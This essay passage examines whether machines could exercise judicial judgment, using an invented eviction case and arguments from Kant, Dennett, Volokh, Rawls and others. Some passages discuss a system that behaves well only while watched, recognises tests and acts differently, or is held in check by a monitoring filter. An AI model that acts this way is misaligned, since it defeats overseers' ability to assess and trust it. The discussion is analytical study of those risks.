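In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment to explain what a machine would be missing. A reckoning system manipulates representations, often with great power, but has no commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgment, for Smith, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. A system capable of judgment would have to direct itself at the world, tell things apart from their representations, and distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible. Above all, these differences would have to matter to it.

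The ward log in Pell's case illustrates the distinction. It has no entry for a night at home. A program that counts nights from the log will reach seventy-four, and nothing in the log indicates that the total may be wrong. Renner knows that a tired nurse kept the log and that her own task is to find out where Pell slept.

Smith builds on John Haugeland, who remarked that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. A person who understands a story about an eviction can care what happens to the tenant. Haugeland thought this capacity to care was part of understanding, so a system to which nothing matters would not fully understand what it processed.

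If Renner cares so much about Pell that she would find for her on any evidence, she should not hear the case. A judge has to care about getting the case right, which is presumably why Smith calls judgment dispassionate. That kind of care is narrower than sympathy and harder to observe. A system could flag the missing entry, ask for the nurse's testimony and lower its confidence until it had an answer. Smith would still call that reckoning unless something was at stake for the system. But then Pell could not tell from the way the system handled her case whether it had judged or reckoned, and she might reasonably care more about how it handled her case than about which of the two it had done.

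Smith saw nothing in current or proposed methods that would lead machines to judge, but he does not say that only humans can. His standard is demanding for people too, since a clerk who stamps the city's request without reading it is reckoning at best. Smith fears that people will give reckoning systems work that needs judgment, but he offers no test for identifying such work. Thomas Hobbes, for whom reason was "nothing but reckoning", would have denied that reckoning and judgment differ.

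### Could judges leave morality to someone else?

Positivists accept that judges make moral judgments, but some think judges should make as few as possible. Davis mentions normative positivism, a view described by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, which holds that morality belongs only at the foundation of law. Judges may have good moral reasons, such as predictability and respect for elected legislatures, to apply enacted rules without asking whether each result is just. If so, the moral thinking is done before Pell's case reaches court, and a machine might be able to apply the rules.

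This works for the sixty-night clause, though it means evicting Pell. It works poorly for a law against treating people unequally, because nobody can apply that law without deciding which differences matter. The premise that legal practice needs moral judgment is therefore true of a legal system that includes standards, but it need not be true of every case. Most tenants who stay away for sixty nights may simply have moved out. A court could leave those cases to a program if someone, or something, could reliably notice the one tenant who was in hospital, an ability that Haenni attributes to feeling.

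### Moral knowledge without feeling

Kant's ethics is hard to use in support of the view that moral knowledge depends on feeling. As Eldem explains, Kant held that moral feeling and conscience follow from awareness of the moral law and play no part in justifying it. A person knows her duty through reason, and awe is the effect that this has on a human mind. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, have even less reason to require feeling in a judge. They would count Pell's distress in the calculation, but whoever did the calculation would not have to share it.

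Davis could accept this and still hold that judging requires a first-person standpoint, since he does not equate that standpoint with emotion. His better argument is that a machine's moral knowledge is only second-hand. A colour-blind chemist can identify red dyes with an instrument, but no instrument detects injustice, so the machine has to rely on people who can recognise it. But the parity objection applies here too, since Renner got most of her moral knowledge from others. The argument shows that somebody must have made moral judgments from a first-person standpoint, but not that every judge must do so afresh in every case.

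The real test of machine judgment is a new kind of case. Davis concedes that a machine should cope when earlier judgments already reflect the differences that matter, but doubts that it would when they do not. For example, the courts in Pell's city may never have dealt with a landlord who put a tenant in hospital, though many courts have refused to let people profit from their own wrongs. To extend that principle to the landlord, a judge has to see that the cases are alike. Researchers can test whether a system that learned from human judgments can do this reliably, without first settling on a theory of subjectivity.

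### What nobody knows about machine consciousness

The premise that AI cannot attain a first-person standpoint is the weakest of the three. Davis relies on science's failure to explain how material things could produce experience. But brains seem to be material too, and science has not explained how they produce it either. If that failure showed that computers have no experiences, it would also show that Renner has none.

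Davis discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese characters by their shapes. The answers she passes out could fool a native speaker, but she understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer could likewise simulate understanding without having it. As Davis points out, Searle never denied that a computer might one day be conscious. Other philosophers see nothing in human biology that would prevent a computer from supporting a mind. Neither side can say which physical states produce consciousness, so neither can settle the matter by inspecting a machine. Asking the machine would not help much either, since a system trained on human writing has learned how people describe their experiences, whether or not it has any of its own.

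A further difficulty is that "first-person standpoint" can mean either being the one who has to decide or having conscious experiences. Davis is persuasive about deciding, since a forecast that Renner will probably rule for Pell is no use to Renner as she makes up her mind. But his doubts about machines mostly concern experience. His argument would fail if a system could be in the position of having to decide without experiencing anything. He would need a separate argument that deciding requires experience, because the uselessness of forecasts does not show that it does.

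### Antislavery judges and the fugitive slave laws

All this assumes that a conscience makes judges better. The legal scholar Robert Cover examined a hard case for that assumption in *Justice Accused* (1975), a study of American judges who opposed slavery but enforced it. The Fugitive Slave Acts of 1793 and 1850 required that people who had escaped to free states be returned to those who claimed to own them. Cover called the judges' predicament the moral-formal dilemma. Levinson and Graber's *Justice Accused at 45* (2022) describes it as the question of whether moral values outweigh the values served by fidelity to the formal legal system.

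A review in the literary magazine VQR quotes Cover's "very tentative" conclusion that judges who faced the dilemma "almost uniformly applied the legal rules". They were also reluctant to develop new legal doctrines that would have made the conflict less stark. One of them was Joseph Swan, the chief justice of Ohio, whose court had to decide in 1859 whether to free a man imprisoned for helping a fugitive escape. Swan admitted that he might do the same if a frightened slave begged him for protection. But if he were then the prisoner and had the power to judge his own case, he trusted that he would have the "moral courage" to send himself back to jail, according to a passage reproduced on the history website Bunk.

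Swan had examined his decision in something very like Kant's inner court, as both accused and judge, and he upheld the law. If he was sincere, his conscience was clear in Kant's sense, but that did not help the prisoner. Cover reports that these judges saw themselves as choosing between liberty and other things they valued, such as the limits of their office and fidelity to a public trust. They had reasons of conscience on both sides, and Swan did not think he was putting law above morality.

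*The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* (2011) disputes that the law forced the choice on antislavery judges. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 left the fate of alleged fugitives to commissioners, who sat without a jury and earned ten dollars for sending a person into slavery but only five for a release. Antislavery lawyers had respectable arguments that this was unconstitutional, although Cover thought the question was settled by then. According to the article, prominent judges upheld the act partly because they believed the Union depended on it. Wisconsin's supreme court found legal grounds to reject the act and declared it unconstitutional in the 1850s, but the federal Supreme Court later overruled that decision.

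If the article is right, the judges had more discretion than they admitted, and "the law left me no choice" was the excuse that Kant attributed to self-love. That counts against relying on a judge's own report that she has searched her conscience. It also matters whose conscience the law would follow. Levinson and Graber observe that judges in the 1960s and 1970s, who were mostly affluent, highly educated white men, would have written the morality of their class into law if they had followed their own values. They add that decent people disagree in good faith about abortion, and one judge's conscience cannot represent all their views.

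### Radbruch's formula

In a 1946 essay, the German jurist Gustav Radbruch tried to define when a judge should stop obeying enacted law. He had been minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, and the Nazis had dismissed him from his professorship. He proposed that enacted law should normally prevail even when it is unjust, because legal certainty is itself valuable, but that a statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. He also argued that a statute is not law at all if its makers deliberately denied equality, which he considered the core of justice.

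The formula would not help Pell. Her eviction is unfair, but a badly drafted housing rule falls well short of intolerable injustice. The formula would have given Swan grounds to free his prisoner, since a law that returns people to slavery denies their equality on purpose. German courts used it after the war to set aside Nazi measures, and drew on it again in the 1990s when convicting East German border guards who had shot people trying to flee. In both periods, the regime that made the laws had already fallen.

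Radbruch blamed legal positivism for leaving German lawyers defenceless against wicked statutes. Many historians doubt this, because judges under the Nazis often went further than the statutes required. From 1935 the criminal code let them punish acts that no statute covered if those acts deserved punishment according to "healthy popular feeling". Keiser and colleagues note that the regime used this phrase as a propaganda threat. This appeal to the sense of right removed a protection the written law had given, and a judge who stuck to the pre-1935 text would have done less harm.

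A sense of justice is therefore only as good as what formed it, whether in a person or a machine. Human judges have one advantage that does not depend on each of them being good. They are many people with separate consciences, and any of them might refuse to apply an unjust law. Few judges refused to apply the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, but Wisconsin's did. If every court had used the same machine, the act would have been applied everywhere or nowhere, and the government that passed it might well have chosen the machine.

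## The functionalist view: judgment is defined by what it does

Functionalists start from the job a judge does, whereas Kantians and defenders of conscience start from what a judge must be like. Engineers define a spark plug by its job too. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that there are indefinitely many ways of being a spark plug, and that understanding engines requires seeing that different devices could fit the same socket. On this view, judging Dora Pell's case means taking in the evidence and the law, weighing them, reaching a ruling that the reasons support, and changing it if someone shows that the reasons are bad. Judge Renner does this with a brain, but a machine that did it with silicon chips would also be judging, even if nobody could write the process down as explicit rules.

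*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) contrasts this approach with the standard view of agency, on which an agent needs inner mental states that cause its intentional actions. On the functionalist side, the philosopher Christian List counts anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has motivations about how they should be, and can act on both, including well-organised firms, states and courts. An appeal court can adopt a position and defend it for decades, although it has no mind apart from its members' minds. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objected, much as critics of machine judges do, that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because real intentions belong to conscious individuals.

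### Volokh's persuasion test

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks courts can avoid this argument about minds. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes assessing a machine judge by its output rather than its method. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker in the American folk song who raced a steam drill. The program and perhaps ten human judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote them and report which ones they found persuasive. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human judge.

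The average matters because the railway could not hire a whole team of men like John Henry, so he lost his trade even though he won his race against the machine. For Volokh, the relevant average depends on the post. A machine candidate for a supreme court would have to match the experienced appellate judges whom a government would normally consider, a higher standard than matching an ordinary trial judge.

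A machine that could write persuasive briefs would need only a small addition to become a judge. It would write the strongest opinion it could for each possible outcome and choose the one most likely to persuade. In Pell's case, it might draft one opinion that ends the tenancy and another that refuses the city's request because the city caused her absence. Volokh treated such a machine as a thought experiment, but the ability to argue like a lawyer is no longer remote. In *Automating oral argument*, Unikowsky imagined a judge asking for three ways the constitutional amendment that ended Prohibition supported a party's case. The amendment was irrelevant, but the AI model Claude readily answered.

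Volokh would judge opinions by whether they persuade rather than whether they are correct, because experts disagree about which rulings are correct or wise. An evaluator who is persuaded by an opinion has concluded that the ruling is right by her own standard, so she can hardly say its author is bad at judging. Volokh makes an exception for findings of fact, where contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers already knew the truth. A machine that could write well about Pell's rights would still have to show that it could tell reliable witnesses from mistaken ones.

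The legal scholars Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen argued that no machine could truly follow a rule. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, they held that a rule-follower must share in the social practices around the rule and give normative weight to obeying it. Volokh answers with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers wrote into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the binding precedents. If expert readers find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He treats compassion the same way. A machine may be incapable of it, but people who want compassionate judgments can ask the panel to reward such judgments.

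Volokh says the machine should "articulate reasons supporting the decision" along with its ruling, but these reasons need not explain how it reached the decision. He thinks human judges, too, often react to a witness first and look for a justification afterwards. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects such machines in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), arguing that a valid ruling must actually rest on the right kind of rationale.

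Even if that objection fails, the test is limited because it measures a machine against the values of the people on the panel. A well-written opinion returning a fugitive would probably have persuaded the judges who enforced the Fugitive Slave Acts. Volokh accepts that different panels would choose different machines, and suggests that elected politicians might serve as evaluators for a supreme court. He would also let a human council review the most divisive constitutional questions. His proposal therefore still relies on human moral judgment, but moves much of it to the selection of the machine, where a mistake would affect every case the machine decided.

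### What the intentional stance allows people to say

A machine could pass Volokh's test without anyone knowing whether it believed what it wrote. Dennett offers a way to settle that too. He distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer works out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its makers intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

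Suppose Pell's lawyer is preparing for a hearing before a machine. She cannot trace the billions of numbers inside it, but she can reason that it believes the ward log is complete, wants to get the facts right, and will ask for the nurse's evidence if she shows that the log has gaps. Dennett holds that if such predictions succeed reliably over a wide range of cases, the machine really has beliefs, because being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way.

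Dennett's test of behaviour seems to count too many things as believers, since a lectern might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because describing it this way doesn't help people predict anything they didn't already know. He does count the thermostat as a believer, though a very poor example of one. If an engineer connected it to a different sensor, it could control the water level in a tank, so its states are hardly about heat. But if she gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer, it could do fewer other jobs. The more she added, the more sense it would make to say that it had beliefs about the temperature of this particular room. So the test also restricts what a real believer can be like inside.

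The program that counts nights is similar to the thermostat, because it could just as easily count the days a library book was overdue. We would have much better reason to attribute beliefs about Pell to a system that questioned the log and asked who owned the bus.

Dennett denies that belief depends only on the observer. Anyone may choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is a fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. If they don't see that the stockbroker is ordering shares, and that he could have done so with quite different movements, they have missed a real pattern. Ebrahimi Afrouzi takes the opposite view, that success with the stance is no evidence of actual beliefs. An earlier passage by Dennett, which Stich (2011) quotes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, is closer to that view, since it calls the stance's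 success a practical matter, whether or not the object "really" has beliefs. By 1981 Dennett had committed himself to the stronger claim that the stance reveals real patterns.

Even the stronger claim does not give the functionalist everything she needs. The intentional stance applies both to a judge who thinks the law binds her and to one who follows it only because she fears reversal on appeal, since both have beliefs and desires. It would let Pell's lawyer say that the machine believes the log and wants to apply the statute, but not yet that the machine has bound itself to apply it.

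### A functional definition of self-commitment

Defining self-commitment functionally means describing what a person or system does when it counts a breach of a norm as its own failure. One such norm is that a judge must rely only on evidence that both sides have had a chance to contest. A system committed to this norm would play five roles, each of which testers could check.

- **It treats breaches as errors.** If the system relied on a housing inspector's note that Pell never saw, it classifies this as a fault in its ruling and not as a new policy. It does so even when it discovers the note itself.
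- **It corrects them.** It reopens Pell's case and looks for the same fault in its other rulings.
- **It holds firm under temptation.** Testers give it another goal, such as clearing a backlog, arrange matters so that a secret document would help, and lead it to think that nobody will check.
- **It revises the norm only for reasons.** It might accept an exception for evidence that would endanger a child. It does not give way because the city's lawyer repeats a demand more angrily.
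- **It accepts others' demands for an account.** When Pell asks why it believed the log, it treats her as entitled to an answer, even if the answer reveals a mistake.

A thermostat plays a crude version of one of these roles, since it corrects departures from its setting, but anyone can change that setting by turning the dial. The program that cannot evict hospital patients also falls short of the definition, because it has no temptation to resist. The definition does not require perfection. Renner may give way to impatience one afternoon and still be committed to fair procedure, if she recognises the lapse and puts it right.

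Revising only for reasons is the hardest role to test, because testers must be able to recognize a reason. If the system abandons its norm after hearing a clever but bad argument, they need some view about fair procedure to decide whether it was open-minded or gullible. That makes the definition less neutral than a functionalist might like, but it is no worse than needing to know chess to test a chess player. It also means that people cannot use the definition to find out which norms a judge ought to have, since a system could be firmly committed to a wicked one.

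### Commitments on a public score

Robert Brandom, who gave the example of the copper coin, has a theory of the role of answering to others. He treats a commitment as a status that people attribute to one another and keep track of. Graves explains that Brandom compares this to keeping score. Each participant in a conversation records what the others have committed themselves to, what follows from it, and which of their claims are compatible. Speakers have a duty to remove incompatible claims.

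If commitments work like this, people can identify a machine's commitments without looking inside it. Lawyers could record that the system accepted the neighbour's evidence on the night in the sixth week, and object if it later treated her as unreliable without explanation. But they would also need to know whose commitments these were, since Brandom holds speakers responsible only for what follows from their own claims. Suppose one copy of a program trusts the neighbour on Monday and another copy, with no memory of the hearing, distrusts her on Tuesday. This could be one judge contradicting itself or two judges disagreeing. The court would have to decide whether the commitments belonged to each copy, to the program or to the institution that runs it.

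Attributing a commitment is also not enough to create one. A careless clerk could keep score for the ward log, but the log would do nothing about its contradictions. The machine has to recognise the score and respond to it, so Brandom's account needs something like the five roles. Popular opinion cannot replace them. As Graves notes, Brandom thinks a whole community can settle what counts as a polite greeting but can be wrong about most other things. Graves also doubts that scorekeeping alone explains moral obligation. It can explain what Renner's findings commit her to, but not why she should treat Pell fairly.

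### A sense of justice without sentience

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer the fullest argument that a machine could have a sense of justice. They build on the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who wanted to find fair terms for a society whose members disagree deeply about religion and morality. For that purpose, he counted people as free and equal persons if they had two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what makes a life worthwhile. Rawls did not mention sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires it, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person in Rawls's political sense. They think present systems lack both powers and future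 ones would probably acquire them only if people designed them to.

Testers can check whether a system understands and applies principles of justice, since Rawls expected citizens to have only a working knowledge of them. Acting *from* the principles is harder to test, because it seems to need the right inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls wanted more than compliance. He was worried about citizens who cooperate while it suits them and would defect as soon as the balance of power shifted. On this reading, the problem with such citizens is that their cooperation is fragile, whatever they feel about it. A system would therefore act from the principles if it kept to them across the full range of circumstances, including when breaking them would serve its interests.

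Researchers could test this by placing the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, then checking whether it applied the same principles in both. They cannot run such an experiment on a person's whole outlook. They may also be able to trace which of a system's internal representations influence its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar admit that a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

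Their argument is less convincing about how engineers might produce this reliability. One mechanism they suggest is software that monitors a system and intercepts forbidden actions. Such a filter could resemble the ropes around Ulysses. If the system would break the norm as soon as someone removed the filter, the filter makes its conduct safe without giving it a commitment. A functionalist could reply that the filter is part of the system, just as Renner's habit of rereading a harsh draft is part of her. But then the whole system would need to be able to examine the norm and revise it for reasons.

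The obvious objection to giving a machine a conception of the good is that nothing can be good *for* something that feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes a disputed theory of welfare, which Rawls's account has to avoid because reasonable citizens reject it. They also describe an artist who lives for her work and does not care whether it makes her happy. She has a conception of the good, and Rawls would not give her claims less weight because her desires were less intense. Similarly, a machine devoted to scientific inquiry could use money to buy computing power. The appeal to neutrality works well for deciding whom a diverse society should treat as a citizen, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether the machine's life can really go well or badly.

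A judge needs a sense of justice more than a conception of the good. Rawls thought that beings with only a sense of justice would have no ends of their own to advance through cooperation, which sounds like an advantage in a judge. A machine that also had a conception of the good would have interests, and a city could no longer treat it as equipment. Volokh suggests replacing AI judges about every three years, as people replace computers. He concedes in a footnote that if such machines came to seem to have rights, they might need other work after leaving the bench, and so might rule with a future employer in mind. Evidence that a machine has the full moral powers of a citizen therefore weakens the case for using it as a cheap and disinterested judge.

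### Autonomy without freely chosen origins

The worry about values that come from others also applies to the conception of the good. A language model can describe such a conception only because developers trained it on a great deal of text, and that training probably inclined it towards some values.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that, for Rawls, autonomy consists of the two moral powers, so a system that exercised them would need nothing more to be autonomous. They add that education and culture also limit which ways of life people find attractive, or even intelligible. Rawls did not conclude that people lack autonomy, presumably because they can revise the outlook they grew up with, though sometimes with great effort. If a machine could do the same, its origins would not count against its autonomy. Requiring a choice free of all prior influence would set a standard that no human could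 meet.

The Kantian reply to the parity objection also depended on whether an agent can review its values. Training can still destroy autonomy, for instance if developers remove a system's ability to question its operator, but the system would then lack autonomy because it had lost that ability.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that machines might revise their outlook more easily than people, because they are more malleable and lack some of the psychological habits that make people cling to old beliefs. But malleability is a doubtful advantage in a judge, because a malleable system might change its view of fairness whenever someone pressed it. A machine judge would have to change its view only in response to good arguments, which is difficult for people too.

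### The psychopath on the bench

The most serious objection to functionalism is that playing a role can be mere imitation. The psychopath, as philosophers imagine him, knows which acts people call wrong and uses moral language fluently, but he doesn't feel bound by any of it. Suppose a Judge Voss is such a man. He writes movingly about Pell's nineteen years in her flat. He corrects his mistakes when lawyers point them out and answers questions patiently, because he wants a promotion. He might well win Volokh's competition, but he would sell a ruling if he were sure he wouldn't get caught.

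If Voss can learn the language of commitment without being committed, surely a machine can too, since it has read far more writing by conscientious people than he has. Its ability to argue from an irrelevant amendment also suggests that it could produce good reasons for almost anything, so a fluent opinion is weak evidence that it is bound by the reasons it gives.

Functionalists can agree that Voss isn't committed to justice, because he plays only part of the role. He gives in to temptation when he thinks nobody is watching, and he is the kind of strategic citizen who worried Rawls. The example shows that persuasive opinions are a poor test of commitment. Volokh could accept this, since he offers persuasion as a test of good judging, not of commitment. But the example still gives courts a reason to want more than his test, because a judge who would take a bribe is dangerous however well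 he writes.

The objector can change the example so that Voss refuses every bribe, even when he could take it safely. He searches for his own errors when nobody else would notice them, and gives up a principle only for a better argument. He still feels nothing. A functionalist would say that the law binds Voss in every way that could matter to Pell, and that he lacks only a feeling that usually accompanies being bound. Kant's followers should find this hard to deny, since Kant did not base knowledge of duty on feeling. Those who agree with Haugeland that understanding requires caring will insist that nothing is at stake for Voss. But observing more of his conduct could not show whether they are right, and they would have to explain why a litigant should prefer a judge who has the feeling and sometimes gives in to temptation.

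In practice, nobody could be sure which Voss was on the bench. The functional definition covers how he would act in all circumstances, but testers see only some of them, and a clever strategist might recognise the tests. The same is true of a machine. As one remedy, a contributor to the AI safety website Alignment Forum suggests in *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* that predictions from the intentional stance should also have to hold in situations unlike those already observed. An observer who thought the machine was committed to fair procedure would have to predict its behaviour correctly in kinds of case that neither she nor its trainers had used before. Such predictions are more likely to succeed if they reflect what produces the behaviour, so inspecting the machine's internal workings would also help.

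Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that nobody can prove the purity of a human motive either. Kant thought people could never be certain even of their own, so it would be unfair to demand such proof from a machine. That is right about proof, but people have more evidence about Renner's motives. She has the same kind of brain as they do and grew up similarly, so when she looks ashamed of a mistake, they can reasonably suppose she feels what they would feel. A machine that learned to describe shame from human writing gives them much less reason to suppose this, so they have to rely more on how it behaves under temptation.

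## Attempts to write moral and legal judgment down as a procedure

If judging is a process, as functionalists hold, it should be possible to write down its steps. The written procedure would have to take a description of Dora Pell's case and return a ruling that a good judge could defend, though it need not resemble how Judge Renner thinks. Recent work in logic, legal theory and AI training shows how much of the procedure people have managed to write down, and where they still have to rely on somebody's judgment.

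### Kant's universal law as a logic

People building machines to reason about right and wrong usually start with a list of rules, such as a ban on causing harm. Olson (2026) points out in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that such a ban forbids a surgeon to cut into a willing patient unless somebody adds an exception, and nobody can list every exception in advance. Such rules also ignore people's purposes. A rule about pollution, for instance, treats a firm that cuts its emissions out of duty the same as one that cuts them for good publicity.

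Olson therefore formalises a test that mentions no particular act, the first formulation of Kant's categorical imperative. To pass, a person must be able to will her maxim, or principle of action, as a law for everyone. In the logic, every maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Philosophers disagree about what makes a maxim fail. Olson adopts the practical reading, which Korsgaard also defends. On this reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the maxim.

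The resulting system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, has four main notions.

- Does(a, b) means that agent a performs action b.
- Causes(x, y) means that doing or omitting x brings about y.
- Wills(a, y) means that a is committed to making y true. An agent who wills something cannot also will its opposite, and she wills whatever follows from what she wills.
- For(x, y) is the maxim of doing x for the purpose y. Anyone who acts on it does x, wills y and takes x to be a cause of y.

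In Olson's main example, Karli needs money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan by promising to repay it, though she does not intend to. The logic universalises her maxim by replacing "Karli" with "everyone" and "Jan" with "someone". The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Karli's maxim is permissible if and only if she can will both this law and the maxim without contradiction.

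The proof that she cannot do so uses three non-moral facts about the world. Someone besides Karli wants travel money. A promise to repay gets a person money only if the lender believes it. People believe such promises only if nobody breaks them. The proof runs as follows.

1. Karli wills the universal law. Since someone else wants travel money, that person makes a false promise, so Karli wills a world that contains false promises.
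2. In that world nobody believes promises to repay, and Karli wills this too because it follows from what she wills.
3. A promise that nobody believes does not bring in money. Karli therefore wills that her promise to Jan will not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills her maxim, and anyone who acts on a maxim takes the action to be a means to the purpose. She therefore wills that her promise will get her the money.
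5. She wills something and its opposite, which the logic rules out, so the maxim is impermissible.

The proof derives the prohibition on lying from facts about lending and the requirement that an agent's will be consistent, without assuming that lying is wrong. Olson gives a similar proof that Karli may not decide never to help others so that she can have more leisure. Everyone needs help at some point to survive, so if she willed that no one help anyone, she would be willing a world in which she was not alive to will anything.

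But the third fact is too strong. As written, it means that one broken promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own lie to Jan would then defeat her purpose, and the contradiction would arise even if nobody universalised her maxim. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, and that the logic would need terms for "few" and "most" to represent this.

Describing the action is a harder problem. If Karli murders Jan, she also "destroys a collection of cells", and a maxim with that description might pass the test. The philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued that choosing the right description takes moral judgment. Olson accepts that the logic may reduce the need for such judgment without removing it.

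Pell's case has the same problem. The city could describe its maxim as evicting a tenant who has slept elsewhere for sixty nights, in order to free a flat. If every landlord did this, evictions would still free flats, so the maxim seems to pass. But it also seems to pass if the city instead describes the tenant as someone its own bus put in hospital. Kant's second formulation, which forbids using people merely as means, might rule out this second maxim, but Olson chose the first formulation because it is the most formal. Under either formulation, somebody has to decide whether the maxim should mention the bus before the logic can be applied.

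### Weighing principles by credence

The logic also assumes that Kant's principle is the right one. A judge may be unsure which principle is right, and knowing more facts would not settle it. This uncertainty about what one ought to do is called normative uncertainty. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) distinguishes it from disagreement, since a judge sitting alone can be uncertain, and from the engineering problem of getting a machine to do what people want. Cox illustrates the engineering problem with a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts the children in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but gave the wrong instruction, whereas a judge with normative uncertainty doesn't know what instruction she would want to give.

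A judge can handle such uncertainty the way an insurer handles risk. She gives each principle a credence, her probability that it is correct. For each ruling, she estimates how serious a wrong it would be if each principle were correct, multiplies that by the principle's credence and adds up the results. She then chooses the ruling with the smallest total.

Suppose Renner has rejected the neighbour's evidence and accepts that Pell was away for seventy-four nights. She is 60 per cent confident that judges should apply an enacted text as written, and 40 per cent confident that they should never let a party profit from its own wrong. If the text should govern, refusing the city's request is a wrong of size 10, because it makes statutes less reliable, though the legislature can repair much of the damage. If the other principle should govern, evicting Pell is a wrong of size 30, because the court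 would take her home for the benefit of the party that injured her. The figures are invented.

| Ruling | Wrong if the text should govern (60%) | Wrong if nobody may profit from a wrong (40%) | Expected wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evict Pell | 0 | 30 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 12 |
| Refuse the city's request | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Renner should refuse the request, even though she thinks the principle that favours eviction is more likely to be correct. With these stakes, she should evict Pell only if her confidence in the text rises above 75 per cent.

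Cox objects to the seemingly simpler method of picking the likelier principle and following it, because this ignores the stakes and can violate dominance, the requirement to prefer an option that is better on one view and no worse on any other. Suppose the statute set no date for Pell to leave, and Renner could give her six months to find another flat. The delay would be no better or worse under the principle of following the text, but it would be a smaller wrong than immediate eviction under the other principle. A judge who had simply picked the text would have no reason to choose the delay.

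The arithmetic is easy to program, but the numbers are hard to justify because neither principle includes a way to compare its wrongs with the other's. If Renner had rated both wrongs at 10, the expected wrong of evicting Pell would have been 4, and Renner should have evicted her. Renner may also doubt that this is the right method. Some constitutional scholars think judges in hard cases should instead try to avoid harm, for instance by considering which party can better bear the loss. Renner could assign credences to the two methods as well, but she would then need another method for combining them.

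### Cox's argument about explanations

Cox uses normative uncertainty to attack the common argument that judges should be human because machines cannot properly explain their decisions. In her analysis, people who demand an explanation want the operative reasons, meaning the features and logic that actually produced the decision, to match the justificatory reasons offered in its support. If they don't match, a litigant cannot tell whether the court has treated her like others in her position. Critics say that machines cannot provide this match, because their workings are too complex to follow or depend on patterns that make no intuitive sense as reasons. Cox does not dispute this, but she argues that good human judges often fail to provide it too.

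Cox imagines a lawsuit. A self-driving car with no passenger is heading for a junction where a van full of students has broken down. Turner, a security researcher, hacks the car but can only make it turn right, into a cyclist named Primo. He sues her, and she pleads public necessity. Under one theory of what judges should do, that defence does not protect someone who used another person's body as a mere means of saving others, but under the other it is a complete defence. The judge finds the theories equally credible, and under both a wrong ruling would be a serious and obvious mistake. Cox thinks the judge may rationally flip a coin, since he has no reason to favour either side.

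However, he should not say so in his opinion. The case has a clear answer under both theories, so an opinion that gave a coin toss as its reason would be wrong under both. If he wrote that opinion, he would be choosing the one ruling he knows to be wrong, even though he is trying to do what he ought to do. He therefore writes that necessity is a complete defence, although that is not why he ruled that way.

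Coin tosses are rare, but Cox thinks the same holds when a judge weighs unequal credences. Renner would write that a landlord may not recover a flat from a tenant it put in hospital, but she would not mention that she thinks this principle is probably mistaken and followed it because of the stakes. So even an honest, unbiased and careful judge may publish reasons that differ from the ones she acted on. A model trained on such opinions would learn the published reasons but not the weighing behind them.

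The argument is effective against anyone who assumes that a judicial opinion records how the judge decided. It is less effective against the more modest demand that someone be able to find out how a decision was made. Renner knows how she weighed the principles and could tell an inquiry, whereas engineers may be unable to reconstruct why a machine decided as it did. The argument also depends on there being no credible theory under which judges should admit their doubts. Cox replies that theories of judging cannot be adapted to fit every case, so a judge will sometimes face a choice in which admitting doubt is wrong under every theory she takes seriously.

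Cox does not conclude that machines should judge. She points out that their supporters assume people know what a better decision is when they answer objections, as they often do, by saying that litigants have a right to one, whoever makes it. A machine's builders usually fix its objectives in advance for a great many cases, while Renner can weigh her doubts afresh in each one. A rule fixed in advance can work well until an unusual case arises, as when a driver who has resolved not to swerve for squirrels meets a kangaroo. Cox thinks that a broad choice made in advance probably suits self-driving cars, since nobody can deliberate during a crash, but that courts may exist partly to confront hard cases as they come. Engineers have begun to design systems that remain uncertain about their objectives, and such a system could keep Renner's doubts open too.

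### Principles and precedents in AI training

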